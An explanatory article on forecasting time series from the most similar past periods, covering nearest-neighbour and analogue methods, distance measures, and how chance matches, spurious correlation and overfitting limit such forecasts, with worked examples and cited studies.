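# Spurious matches and overfitting when forecasts are trained on the most similar past periods

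## What does it mean to choose a training window by similarity?

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as the hourly price of electricity or the monthly mean temperature of a town. A forecast estimates future values of the series, and its horizon is the number of steps ahead that it covers. Most forecasting methods contain quantities that have to be estimated from past data, such as how strongly today's price depends on yesterday's. The training window is the part of the past used to estimate them. It is usually the whole record or the most recent part of it. Some forecasters instead search the record for the periods that most resemble the present, and either train on those or assume that what followed them will follow now.

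### Why not all of history, or just the latest part?

Training on the whole record can be a problem because the rules behind a series can change. Econometricians call an abrupt change a structural break. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) defines a break in a regression, a formula that predicts one variable from others, as a change, at some date, in the coefficients or the size of the random errors. Mixing data from both sides of the break biases the estimates, which means they are off in a consistent direction.

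The obvious remedy is to drop everything before the break, but Pesaran and Timmermann showed that this can be a mistake, because fewer data make noisier estimates. An example in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) makes the trade-off easy to see. The mean of a series shifts from μ₁ to μ₂ after observation 250, and at observation 501 the forecaster can average either the last 250 values or all 500. The long average lands about halfway between the old mean and the new one, so its squared bias is a quarter of the squared shift. On the other hand it has half the variance. If the noise has the same variance σ² throughout, the two windows do equally well when

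$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4}=\frac{\sigma^2}{250}-\frac{\sigma^2}{500},$$

which works out at a shift of about 0.09 standard deviations. Below that, the old data help even though they come from the wrong regime. Pesaran and Timmermann's more general result is that it pays to keep more of the old data when the break is small, when the noise grew at the break, and when few observations have accumulated since.

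In practice nobody knows the date or size of the break, but choosing the length of the recent window from the data helps. In simulations in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), this lowered the ratio of the forecast error to the full-sample error by at least 0.28 when the series contained a break or a gradual drift. For monthly inflation, *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compares windows of 60 to 360 months and favours 120 to 240.

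But the most recent data can also be the wrong data to train on, however long the window. Analysts in finance commonly use the last 60 or 120 months, and *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) describes how this failed in the financial crisis because the short windows covered only calm years and so understated the uncertainty. Data from an earlier turbulent period might have worked better.

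The argument for choosing a training window by similarity is that conditions recur, so the useful data may lie far back. Serafin and Nitka (2025) make this argument for power markets in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, because the weather can change how prices behave so quickly that even a very short recent window mixes several regimes. They look for the days when conditions were most like the present, and care less about how recent those days are.

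### Where the idea comes from

Weather forecasters were the first to predict from similar past periods. Until the First World War, they relied largely on experience and their memory of similar past maps, according to Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012) in *The prediction of future from the past*. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz turned this practice into a mathematical procedure called the method of analogues, where an "analogue" is a match. For a 1969 study, he took five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere, compared each map with its closest match from other years, and measured how fast the two diverged, according to Platzer and Chapron in *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*.

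Lorenz wanted to know how predictable the atmosphere is. He had little faith in forecasting from analogues. He preferred to solve the physical equations, and he expected to find no truly good match in the record. Researchers still use the method, recently in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026). Statisticians arrived at much the same procedure, which they call k-nearest-neighbour regression, where k is the number of matches.

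### The search, step by step

1. Take the most recent stretch of the series, say the last L values. This is the query window.
2. If shape matters more than level, normalise: put the query window and every past window on a common scale.
3. Compute a distance between the query window and each candidate window, that is, each past stretch of the same length that the search may choose. A small distance means high similarity. The full set of candidates is the archive.
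4. Rank the candidates by distance.
5. Keep the k closest. These are the matches.
6. Make a forecast from the matches and their continuations, the values that came after them.

Suppose the last three values of a series were 4, 6 and 5, and the archive holds six candidate windows.

| Candidate | Values | Continuation | Euclidean distance | Correlation with query | Distance after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
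| A | 4, 7, 5 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| B | 5, 6, 6 | 8 | 1.41 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| C | 14, 16, 15 | 13 | 17.32 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 6, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.83 | −1.00 | 3.46 |
| E | 3, 3, 7 | 9 | 3.74 | 0.00 | 2.45 |
| F | 8, 9, 5 | 4 | 5.00 | 0.24 | 2.14 |

The fourth column holds the most common measure, Euclidean distance. For a query window q and a candidate c it is

$$d(q,c)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{L}(q_i-c_i)^2}.$$

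The differences for A are 0, 1 and 0, so its distance is 1. With k = 2, the matches are A and B. Their continuations are 6 and 8, so the forecast is the average, 7.

Candidate C comes last in this ranking, yet it has exactly the shape of the query, ten units higher. A forecaster who cares about shape will prefer the correlation distance, one minus the Pearson correlation:

$$d_{r}(q,c)=1-r,\qquad r=\frac{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}},$$

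where the bars mark each window's own mean. The two measures are close relatives. If one first normalises each window, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2L(1 − r), an identity that Mendoza-Cardenas, Silva and Brockmeier (2026), in *QSMP*, use to speed up searches of very long series. Ranking by correlation and ranking by normalised Euclidean distance therefore come to the same thing.

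Normalising changes the ranking, and the two closest windows are now C and A. C's continuation must be shifted to the query's level before it can be used. It is 13, which is 2 below C's mean of 15, so it becomes 3, which is 2 below the query's mean of 5. The same conversion, with a change of scale, turns A's continuation into 5.4. Averaging the two gives a forecast of 4.2. Since the last value was 5, normalised distance predicts a fall, while raw distance predicts a rise, and the six windows give no way to tell which is right.

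Rakthanmanon, Campana and colleagues (2012), in *Searching and Mining Trillions of Time Series Subsequences under Dynamic Time Warping*, insist on normalising each window separately. In one test, a program classified movement traces from video by whether the actor had a gun, using the nearest example, and was wrong in 8.7% of cases. The error rate rose to 32.6% when they randomly shifted the level of the traces by up to 10%, as a tilted camera might.

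That is good evidence for normalising when the task is to recognise shapes. It is less certain to carry over to forecasting, because the level of a price may itself help predict what comes next. Serafin and Nitka, for example, compare days on the levels of prices and fuel costs. Normalising also magnifies small variations in nearly flat windows, and Mendoza-Cardenas and colleagues note that these windows then look spuriously close to many other low-amplitude windows.

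Both formulas compare the first value with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Dynamic time warping lets one point pair with several. It lays out a grid of the differences between every point of one window and every point of the other, then finds the path from one corner to the opposite one with the smallest total difference, moving only between neighbouring cells and never backwards in time. The windows (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) contain the same bump one step apart; their Euclidean distance is 1.41 and their warping distance is zero. Users normally limit how far the path may stray from the diagonal. A path that stays on the diagonal gives the Euclidean distance, so the warping distance is never larger than that, even when the windows have nothing in common.

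Some searches don't compute a distance between the query and each candidate. Bokde, Asencio-Cortés and colleagues (2017), in *PSF*, describe a method that sorts whole days into a few types and labels each day in the record by its type. It then finds earlier occurrences of the most recent short sequence of labels and averages the days that came next.

In a real archive, the candidates overlap. Under the scheme in *Time Series Forecasting with KNN in R* (Martínez, Frías and colleagues, 2019), eleven years of monthly data and a twelve-month window give 120 candidates, the last of which shares eleven months with the query. Many searches therefore exclude matches from a range of dates around the query window, called an exclusion zone.

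The number of matches, k, also matters. If k is very small, noise in one or two continuations can swing the forecast, and if it is very large, the matches no longer resemble the present. Martínez and colleagues mention setting k to the square root of the number of candidates as a rule of thumb.

### What to do with the matches

The simplest use is to copy the continuation of the best match, or to average several. Martínez and colleagues do this for a monthly temperature series that ends in December 1930. The two twelve-month windows closest to the year 1930 were followed by 34.8 and 40.0 degrees, so the forecast for January 1931 is their average, 37.4. A common refinement weights each continuation by 1/d², which in the small example moves the forecast from 7 to 6.7, towards the continuation of A, the closer match. To forecast several steps, a forecaster can average whole continuations, or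 forecast one step, append it to the series and search again.

A forecaster can instead fit a model on the matches alone. Serafin and Nitka describe each day by eight variables, including the previous day's prices, the expected demand net of wind and solar power, and fuel costs. They compute the Euclidean distance between the day they want to forecast and each earlier day in a window of up to 728 days. In one version, they keep the closest 182 or 364 days, estimate a regression on those days only, and apply it to the current values to get the forecast. Nasiadka, Nitka and Weron (2022), in *Calibration window selection based on change-point detection for forecasting electricity prices*, also fit their models to similar subperiods, but find them with an algorithm that detects change points.

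Unlike averaging, which combines past outcomes, this method uses the similar past periods to fit a relationship between values. In the small example, the model could be a straight line that predicts the next value from the last one. The line through A (5, then 6) and B (6, then 8) predicts 6 for a query that ends in 5.

The remaining use keeps all of history and weights it by similarity. Serafin and Nitka also do this in a regression that weights each day by the inverse of its distance. They warn that if one past day is extremely close, it takes nearly all the weight. Averaging all the continuations of the six windows with weights of 1/d² gives 6.4.

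### How a search can mislead

The straight line through A and B fits its training data exactly, but it would have done so whatever the two continuations had been, because a line can pass through any two points with different starting values. Adding the third-closest window, D, lowers the prediction from 6 to 4.5. This is a small example of overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its training data along with any lasting pattern, so it fits those data well and predicts new data badly. The size of the errors on the training data therefore does not reliably show how accurate the forecasts will be, as the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warns.

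Two stretches of data can also be spuriously correlated, rising and falling together without a common cause or a lasting link. If the query resembles a candidate window only in this way, what followed the candidate doesn't help predict what will follow the query, however high the correlation.

The usual check is a backtest, which tries the forecasting rule on past data as if someone had used it at the time. Arslan, Dağıdır and Işlak (2023), in *An overview of time series point and interval forecasting based on similarity*, ran one on Californian road traffic. For each moment they forecast, they searched only the data up to that moment. They also had to choose the search settings before running the search. They tried windows of 2 to 20 values and 5 to 200 matches, and windows of 14 values with 25 matches did best on the data they had set aside for tuning.

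A similarity search creates more opportunities for overfitting than usual, because the analyst chooses the training data as well as the model. Chance matches arise because a large archive will contain some window close to the query even if nothing connects the two. Selection bias is the gap between the measured and true accuracy of an option chosen because it measured best. Look-ahead leakage is the use in a backtest of information that was not available at the forecast date. The last two also occur in forecasting without similarity searches. *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* reproduces the statistician Chris Chatfield's list of unfair ways to "improve" a forecast, which includes picking the model that best predicts the test data and then quoting its score on those same data. The list also includes giving a model the values that its explanatory variables took during the test period, which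 no forecaster could have known.

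## How close a match will chance produce?

The search always returns the closest candidate, even if nothing connects the query window to anything in the archive. How similar that match looks depends on the length of the windows and the number of candidates, and even more on how smoothly the series moves.

### The best of N unrelated windows

The simplest case is white noise, a series of independent draws from one distribution, here a normal one. Two unrelated windows of m points each (m is L in the distance formulas) have a true correlation of zero, but their measured correlation r varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(m − 1). That is 0.23 for 20 points and 0.13 for 60.

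The best of many candidates lies far out in the tail of this scatter. There r no longer behaves like a normal variable, because it cannot exceed 1. The usual fix is a transformation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, which *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) recommends for simple bounds on a correlation:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

For unrelated windows z is close to normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(m − 3). So the question becomes how large the largest of N standard normal draws will be. The largest stays below y only if all N of them do, which has probability Φ(y)^N, where Φ(y) is the probability that a single draw falls below y. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its mean is

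$$E_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} y\,N\,\varphi(y)\,\Phi(y)^{N-1}\,dy,$$

where φ(y) is the normal density. The integral has no simple closed form, but Grossmann evaluates it numerically for N = 1,000 and gets 3.241. Undoing Fisher's transformation then gives the best correlation to expect from chance:

$$r_{\text{best}}\approx\tanh\!\left(\frac{E_N}{\sqrt{m-3}}\right).$$

With 1,000 candidates and 20 points, this is tanh(3.241/√17), or about 0.66. With 60 points it is 0.40. (Fisher's transformation is itself an approximation, and the exact distribution of r gives 0.67 and 0.41.)

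| Candidates N | Expected maximum E_N | Shortcut √(2 ln N) | Best r, m = 20 | Best r, m = 60 | Best r, m = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

If an analyst had picked one past window in advance and found a correlation of 0.66 over 20 points, that would be strong evidence of a connection. Chance alone produces such a value less than once in a thousand pairs, and the conventional 5% test requires a correlation of only 0.44. But in a search of a thousand candidates, about 25 will pass 0.44 even if every one is noise. After normalising, two unrelated windows of 20 points are typically 6.3 apart, but the closest of a thousand is only about 3.7 away.

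The table also shows that the archive has to grow enormously to make much difference. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) closely fits the expected maximum with (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴ for N up to 100 million, and ln ln N grows very slowly. Lengthening the window has a much larger effect, at least for white noise.

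Many calculations use √(2 ln N) in place of E_N. At N = 1,000 this gives 3.72, which is 15% too high, and it would put the best correlation over 20 points at 0.72. The reason lies in the tail of the normal distribution. Let b be the level that one draw in N exceeds on average. For large b, the chance of exceeding it is about

$$\frac{1}{b\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-b^2/2}.$$

The shortcut drops the fraction in front and solves e^(−b²/2) = 1/N. But near b = 3 that fraction is about 0.13, so the shortcut treats high values as almost eight times more common than they are. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, prove that

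$$2\ln N-\ln(4\pi\ln N)\;<\;b^2\;<\;2\ln N.$$

For N = 1,000, these bounds put b between 3.06 and 3.72. It is actually 3.09, close to the lower end. The mean of the maximum is slightly higher, at 3.24, because the maximum has a long upper tail. The shortcut becomes accurate as N grows, but it is still 8% too high at a million candidates.

### The whole distribution of the best correlation

An average doesn't tell an analyst how surprising a particular match is. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive the distribution of what they call the maximum spurious correlation. They consider a response variable and a large set of candidate variables that have nothing to do with it, and let R be the largest correlation, of either sign, between the response and any candidate. If the candidates are also uncorrelated with one another, then for large m and N

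$$P\left(mR^2-2\ln N+\ln\ln N\le t\right)\;\to\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^{-t/2}}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right).$$

For 1,000 candidates and 60 points, the formula gives a median best correlation of 0.44, and the best correlation exceeds 0.53 in one search out of twenty. The median is above the 0.40 in the table mainly because the formula also counts strong negative correlations, which is like having 2,000 candidates.

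The theorem assumes that the m observations are independent and that the variables have light tails, roughly as light as those of the normal distribution. Fan and colleagues believe that the tail condition cannot be relaxed much, so the theorem may not apply to financial returns, which have heavy tails. The logarithm of N must also be small compared with the seventh root of m. This condition concerns limits and sets no sharp threshold, but for 60 points and 1,000 candidates the logarithm is 6.9 and the seventh root is 1.8, so short windows are far from meeting it. For normal data, this matters very little at 60 points, where an exact calculation gives a median of 0.43. At 20 points, the limit formula gives 0.76 and the exact median is 0.69.

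The candidates may be correlated with each other, and Fan and colleagues prove a more general result for that case. The distribution then depends on those correlations, and they estimate it by simulation from the data. They also ran experiments with 1,000 candidates and 50, 100 or 200 observations. In one version all the candidates were independent, and in the other half of them had pairwise correlations of 0.8. The results differed slightly between the two versions.

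For time series, the serious problem is the first assumption, because the points inside a window are not independent observations. Today's temperature, for example, is close to yesterday's.

### When neighbouring values are alike

The simplest model of such a series is the first-order autoregression, in which each value is a fraction φ of the one before plus fresh noise:

$$x_t=\varphi x_{t-1}+e_t.$$

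(This φ is a number, not the normal density.) Values k steps apart then have correlation φᵏ. If two windows x and y come from unrelated stretches of such series, and both have mean zero, their correlation is in essence an average of the products x₁y₁, x₂y₂ and so on. Products k steps apart have correlation φᵏ · φᵏ = φ²ᵏ. Adding up these terms gives the variance of the average,

$$\operatorname{var}(r)\approx\frac1m\left(1+2\varphi^2+2\varphi^4+\dots\right)=\frac1m\cdot\frac{1+\varphi^2}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

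With independent points the variance would be about 1/m. So the windows carry as much information about the correlation as

$$m_{\text{eff}}=m\,\frac{1-\varphi^2}{1+\varphi^2}$$

independent points. This is the effective sample size, an idea that *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* traces to the statistician Maurice Bartlett in 1935. With φ = 0.9, 60 points are worth 60 × 0.19/1.81, which is about 6. Ernst and Huang (2023), in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*, prove that for series with normal noise the correlation does approach a normal distribution with this variance as the windows lengthen.

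Autocorrelation can greatly reduce the number of independent observations in a real record. In *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022), 480 monthly values spanning 40 years are equivalent to about 50 independent observations under one pattern of autocorrelation found in climate data and about 25 under another.

The correction disappears if either of the two series is white noise, because the product of the two autocorrelations is then zero. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) makes this point about ordinary significance tests. The correction rarely disappears in a similarity search, because the query and the candidates usually come from the same series, so if one is smooth the others are too.

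Replacing 60 with 6.3 in the formula for the best correlation among 1,000 candidates raises the result from 0.40 to 0.94. That is too high, because the correction exaggerates the tails when few effective points remain. In *On Bartlett's Test for Correlation Between Time Series*, Anděl and Antoch (1998) cite a case with 30 points and φ = 0.9 in which the 5% threshold is 0.87 by Bartlett's method but 0.71 by simulation. They also ran their own experiments, with 100,000 independent pairs of series for each setting. With 50 points, 1% of pairs had correlations above 0.64 when the coefficients were 0.8 and 0.9, and above 0.33 when they were 0.1 and 0.2. With the higher coefficients, a search through 1,000 independent candidates would therefore find about ten with correlations above 0.64.

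### Random walks

As φ approaches 1, the effective sample size falls towards zero and the formula stops being useful. At φ = 1 the series is a random walk (the running total of independent steps), which is a common first model for share prices. Chance correlations are then larger and do not shrink as the windows get longer.

Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England fell, and so did the death rate. The correlation between the two was 0.95. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, the statistician Udny Yule (1926) pointed out that, by the usual test, the odds against such a value arising by chance were many millions to one, yet nobody would believe that the two were connected.

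Yule then produced nonsense correlations on purpose. For each of three kinds of series, he computed 600 correlations between unrelated samples of ten observations.

- For purely random series, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, as theory predicts.
- For random walks, the standard deviation was 0.51. Yule's first attempt had given erratic results, so he repeated it by drawing numbered cardboard discs from a bag and adding up the numbers as he went.
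- For series whose steps were themselves running totals, more than a third of the correlations were beyond ±0.9, and about 58% were beyond ±0.8. Values near zero were the rarest.

Smoothing data before searching for matches pushes the series toward the third kind, Yule's worst case, because the steps in a moving average of a random walk also resemble their neighbours.

Longer windows don't cure the problem Yule found in very short samples. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) reviews mathematical work since Yule showing that, as independent walks get longer, the standard deviation of the correlation between them settles at about 0.49. The paper also examines distance correlation, which can detect nonlinear relationships as well. Across 2,000 pairs of independent walks, distance correlation averaged 0.51 when each walk had 50 points and 0.50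 when each had 5,000. For the steps of the same walks, which are white noise, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.025.

Zhu and Xie also prove that the limiting distribution of this measure covers the whole range from 0 to 1. For any threshold below 1, a fixed share of unrelated pairs will exceed it, however long the windows are. A large enough archive of independent random walks therefore contains a match above any such threshold. The same is true when the windows come from one series, as they usually do in a similarity search. Two stretches of a single random walk that don't overlap have independent steps, so once each stretch's mean is subtracted, they are as unrelated as stretches of two different walks.

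Chance also produces spurious relationships in regressions, which matters to forecasters who train a model on their matches. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each with 50 points, and regressed one on the other. The relationship was significant at the 5% level in 76 of the pairs, when a valid test would have given about five. The test statistic averaged 4.5 in absolute value, when it should have averaged 0.8. They estimated that the threshold for significance would have to be 11.2 instead of the usual 2. With five unrelated walks as explanatory variables instead of one, the relationship was significant 96% of the time, and the regression appeared to explain 59% of the variation on average.

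When Granger and Newbold used step-to-step changes instead of levels, the rate of false findings with one explanatory variable dropped to 8%, and the regressions explained almost nothing. In a real case they give, a regression of British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money stock and on government and other independent spending had an adjusted R² of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes.

This suggests that a similarity search should compare changes rather than levels. If the series is a random walk, its changes are white noise and the first table applies again. But Granger and Newbold warn that differencing does not always solve the problem, and they suggest building models with both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. A search on changes also discards the level, which may be what made two periods alike.

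### Overlapping candidates

So far every candidate has been a separate draw. In practice the search slides a window along the record one step at a time, so 1,000 candidates of 60 points come from only 1,059 values. At most 17 of those windows are completely separate. If the query is white noise, the effective N is still close to 1,000 despite the overlap, because shifting the window by one step pairs every value of the query with a different value of the record, and the new correlation is almost unrelated to the old one.

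In a smooth series, neighbouring candidates do give nearly the same answer. For two first-order autoregressions with the same φ, the match scores of candidates k steps apart have a correlation of about

$$\varphi^k\left(1+k\,\frac{1-\varphi^2}{1+\varphi^2}\right).$$

With φ = 0.9, this is 0.99 for adjacent windows, 0.71 for windows ten steps apart and 0.38 for windows twenty steps apart. The effective number of candidates is then roughly 100 out of 1,000, according to a standard formula for how often a smooth random curve rises above a high level.

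Autocorrelation lowers the best chance correlation by reducing the number of independent candidates, but raises it by reducing the number of independent points in each window. The second effect is much stronger, because the expected maximum depends only weakly on the number of candidates, N. In the rough formula with 6.3 effective points, going from 1,000 candidates to 100 lowers the best correlation only from 0.94 to 0.88, still far above the 0.40 for white noise.

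Because periods overlap, several close matches may also come from the same stretch of the series. If the best match in a smooth daily series starts on a Tuesday, the runner-up may well start on the Monday or Wednesday. Their continuations share nearly all their values, so averaging them does not combine independent evidence.

Even with only two series, sliding one past the other is a search. In *Comments on a Paper of Coen et al*, Box and Newbold plotted the correlations between a British share index and car production at shifts of up to 20 steps in either direction, beside the same plot for two unrelated random walks. Granger and Newbold cite this work to show how easily one can arrive at a spurious model.

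### Flexible measures of similarity

A search that can adjust each candidate before comparing it is more likely to find a close match by chance. Suppose it tries each of 1,000 white-noise candidates at five speeds, stretching or squeezing it in time, and keeps the best fit. If the five versions were independent, there would be 5,000 candidates, and the best correlation over 20 points would rise from 0.66 to 0.71. The actual increase is smaller because the versions resemble one another.

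Dynamic time warping is far more permissive, because it can stretch one part of a window and squeeze another. Even for two windows of ten points, there are 1,462,563 paths through the grid, and the method picks the one that makes the windows look most alike. Most of those paths are similar to one another, so they don't count as a million separate attempts. But the method can still turn a poor match into a perfect one, as in the earlier example of the same bump one step apart, where the correlation is −0.33 but the warping distance is zero. An analyst who uses the same threshold for "close" as with Euclidean distance will therefore accept more chance matches. The usual limit on the path reduces the problem.

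Free rescaling also adds candidates. Normalising readmits those that raw distance rules out because of their level or the size of their swings. In a random walk that has drifted a long way, this can increase the plausible candidates from a handful to the entire archive. Allowing candidates to be flipped upside down as well doubles the number of possible matches, which for 1,000 candidates and 20 points raises the best correlation from 0.66 to 0.68.

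Chance correlation increases most when candidates are combined with freely chosen weights, for example by fitting a weighted sum of past windows to the query. Fan and colleagues show that, for N uncorrelated candidates and m points, m times the squared correlation of the best combination of s candidates behaves like the sum of the s largest of N squared normal draws. With 200 points and 1,000 unrelated candidates, the correlation is about 0.24 for the best single candidate and about 0.49 for the best combination of five.

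## Does a closer match give a better forecast?

A similarity search measures the distance between two windows, but the forecast comes from the continuation of the matched window, which isn't included in that distance. A close match is therefore useful only if similar windows have similar continuations. Cecconi and colleagues quote the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's version of this condition: "from like antecedents follow like consequents".

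To see what can go wrong, write the continuation of a window x as f(x) + ε. Here f(x) is the part that the window determines, and ε is independent noise with variance σ². If a forecaster copies the continuation of candidate c as the forecast for query q, the error is

$$[f(c)-f(q)]+[\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_q].$$

If f is continuous, the first bracket shrinks as the match gets closer, but the second has variance 2σ² no matter how long the search runs. Which bracket matters more depends on the kind of series.

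### Chaos, cycles and random walks

In a deterministic system the present state fixes the future, so σ is zero. Such a system is chaotic if small differences between two states grow exponentially. A match that starts at distance δ₀ is about δ₀e^(λT) away after time T, where λ is a constant called the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stays within a tolerance Δ until

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

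Closer matches give better forecasts here, but the returns diminish quickly, because each halving of δ₀ adds only 0.69/λ to the useful horizon. For tides, Cecconi and colleagues cite an effective λ of about 5 per day, so a match twice as close extends the forecast by roughly three hours.

This assumes that the system still follows the same rules as it did in the archive. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2020), in *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems*, drop that assumption and find that, for close matches, the error of copying is approximately

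$$\text{(effect of changed rules)}+J\,(c-q),$$

where J is a matrix that describes how the system stretches small differences over the horizon. The first term is the same for every match, so a closer match does nothing to reduce it.

In a series that repeats a fixed pattern with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the search helps only by finding windows at the same point in the cycle as the current one. Among those windows, a closer match is due to chance. Two such windows of L points still differ by about σ√(2L), or 4.9σ for 12 points, because each has its own noise. A window at a distance of 3σ is no better a guide than one at 5σ. Copying what followed either one gives a mean squared error of 2σ² at any horizon.

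The steps of a random walk are independent, so a forecast that copies the change over the h steps after the match has a mean squared error of 2hσ², where σ² is the variance of each step. A forecast of no change has an error of hσ², so copying doubles the error even when the match is perfect. Random walks also produce some of the highest chance correlations, so the search finds its most convincing matches in series where they help the forecast least.

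Real series are usually mixtures, and the window often leaves out relevant information. In September 2014, forecasters were unsure whether El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, would develop. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014) compares the latest 13 months of sea surface temperature with earlier years back to 1950, using a Euclidean distance that gives recent months more weight. Three of the six closest years led to El Niño. Temperatures the following January ranged from 0.3°C below normal to 1.4°C above, a spread only somewhat smaller than that of randomly chosen years. The article attributes this to the short record, which contains few close matches, and to the information missing from a single temperature series.

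### How much history does a close match need?

Whether a closer match gives a better forecast depends mainly on the system's dimension D, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to specify its state. If each quantity varies over a range R, a random past state lies within ε of the present one with a probability of about (ε/R)^D. The archive must therefore hold about (R/ε)^D states before a match that close is likely. For a match within a tenth of the range, that is about a thousand states in three dimensions, a million in six and 10¹⁶ in sixteen.

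The dimension can be much smaller than the number of variables. Cecconi and colleagues simulated a simple chaotic model of the atmosphere with 20 variables and then with 21. Because of the settings they chose, the larger version had the lower dimension, 3.1 against 6.6. They easily found matches within 1% of the system's full extent in the larger version, but ten million past states were not enough to find matches that close in the smaller one. Small-scale turbulence gives tidal water a very high dimension, but at the scales that matter to shipping, the water level behaves as if it had only three or four dimensions, which makes close matches easier to find.

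In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool worked out how large an archive must be to give a 95% chance of at least one good match. Suppose two random states agree closely enough in any one dimension with probability α. They agree in all D dimensions with probability α^D, so an archive of N independent states must satisfy

$$N>\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha^{D})}\approx\frac{3}{\alpha^{D}}.$$

For weather maps of the whole Northern Hemisphere, matched to within observational error, van den Dool arrived at about 10³⁰ years of records.

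A forecaster can look for matches over a smaller area. For 12-hour forecasts at one location, van den Dool had earlier needed to match conditions only within a radius of about 900 km, and he usually found several good matches. Forecasts from these matches were more accurate than forecasts that assumed no change, and the margin grew at the second time step.

The formula gives the archive needed for a chosen distance. In practice the archive is fixed, and the forecaster wants to know how close its matches will be. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances*, derive this for the closest match, the second closest and so on. On a suitable scale, the number of past states within distance r follows a Poisson distribution with mean Nr^D. The k-th closest match lies beyond r exactly when fewer than k states lie within r, and differentiating that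 probability gives the density of its distance:

$$p_k(r)=D\,N\,r^{D-1}\,\frac{(N r^{D})^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}\,e^{-N r^{D}}.$$

The average distance is about (k/N)^(1/D). The distribution leads to these figures:

| Dimension | Growth in the archive that halves the distances | Average distance of the 40th match, relative to the closest | Standard deviation of the closest distance, relative to its mean |
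|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 7.1 | 52% |
| 6 | 64 times | 2.0 | 19% |
| 16 | 65,536 times | 1.3 | 8% |

In sixteen dimensions, the best match is hardly closer than the fortieth, and its distance would be about the same with a different historical archive. The similarity score therefore does little to distinguish good matches from mediocre ones.

Platzer and colleagues tested the theory on a chaotic system with three variables. They drew 600 archives of each of three sizes, and the distances followed the predicted distribution. They also tested it on five years of hourly winds at 8,190 points off the coast of Brittany. The winds had an average dimension of about 16. Because successive hours are so alike, the roughly 40,000 hours were equivalent to only 1,500 to 3,000 independent states. The theory predicted the average distances well but overestimated their scatter. At this dimension,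 finding matches twice as close would require more than 300,000 years of data.

Forecasters therefore often compare fewer variables, or a few combinations of them. This makes the matches closer, but partly because the distance leaves out more information about each state. Forecasters who use several matches have to reduce the number of dimensions even further. If the closest of 10,000 states meets some standard of closeness in ten dimensions, the 25th closest meets it in only about six. Platzer and colleagues point out that their formulas don't measure how much information this reduction discards, and for forecasting, the remaining variables may be too few to represent how the system behaves.

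### How many matches to average

If the noise in the continuations is independent, a forecast that averages k of them has an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+b_k^2.$$

The first term is the noise in the outcome itself, which no forecast can remove. The second is the noise left in the average. The bias b_k is the average difference between f at the matches and f at the query, and it usually grows with k because the later matches are further from the query.

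For example, if an archive has 1,000 states in two dimensions and the bias is proportional to the distance of the k-th match, then b_k = C(k/1,000)^(1/2). If C² is 10σ², the squared bias is 0.01kσ². The table gives the two terms that depend on k, in units of σ².

| Matches k | Noise, 1/k | Squared bias, 0.01k | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
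| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Ten matches are best, and the single closest match does as badly as a hundred. For other dimensions and archive sizes, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$k^*=\left(\frac{D\sigma^2}{2C^2}\right)^{D/(D+2)}N^{2/(D+2)}.$$

At this k, the sum of the two terms shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/(D+2)). Halving the sum takes four times as much data in two dimensions and 512 times as much in sixteen. If the matches surround the query evenly, much of the bias cancels and the best k is larger than the formula gives.

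The two processes described earlier give the smallest and largest values of the best k. Without noise, the best forecast uses only the closest match. In a random walk, the changes that follow distant matches are no more biased than those that follow close ones, so the best forecast uses the whole archive. That forecast is the average past change, so searching for similar periods does not improve it.

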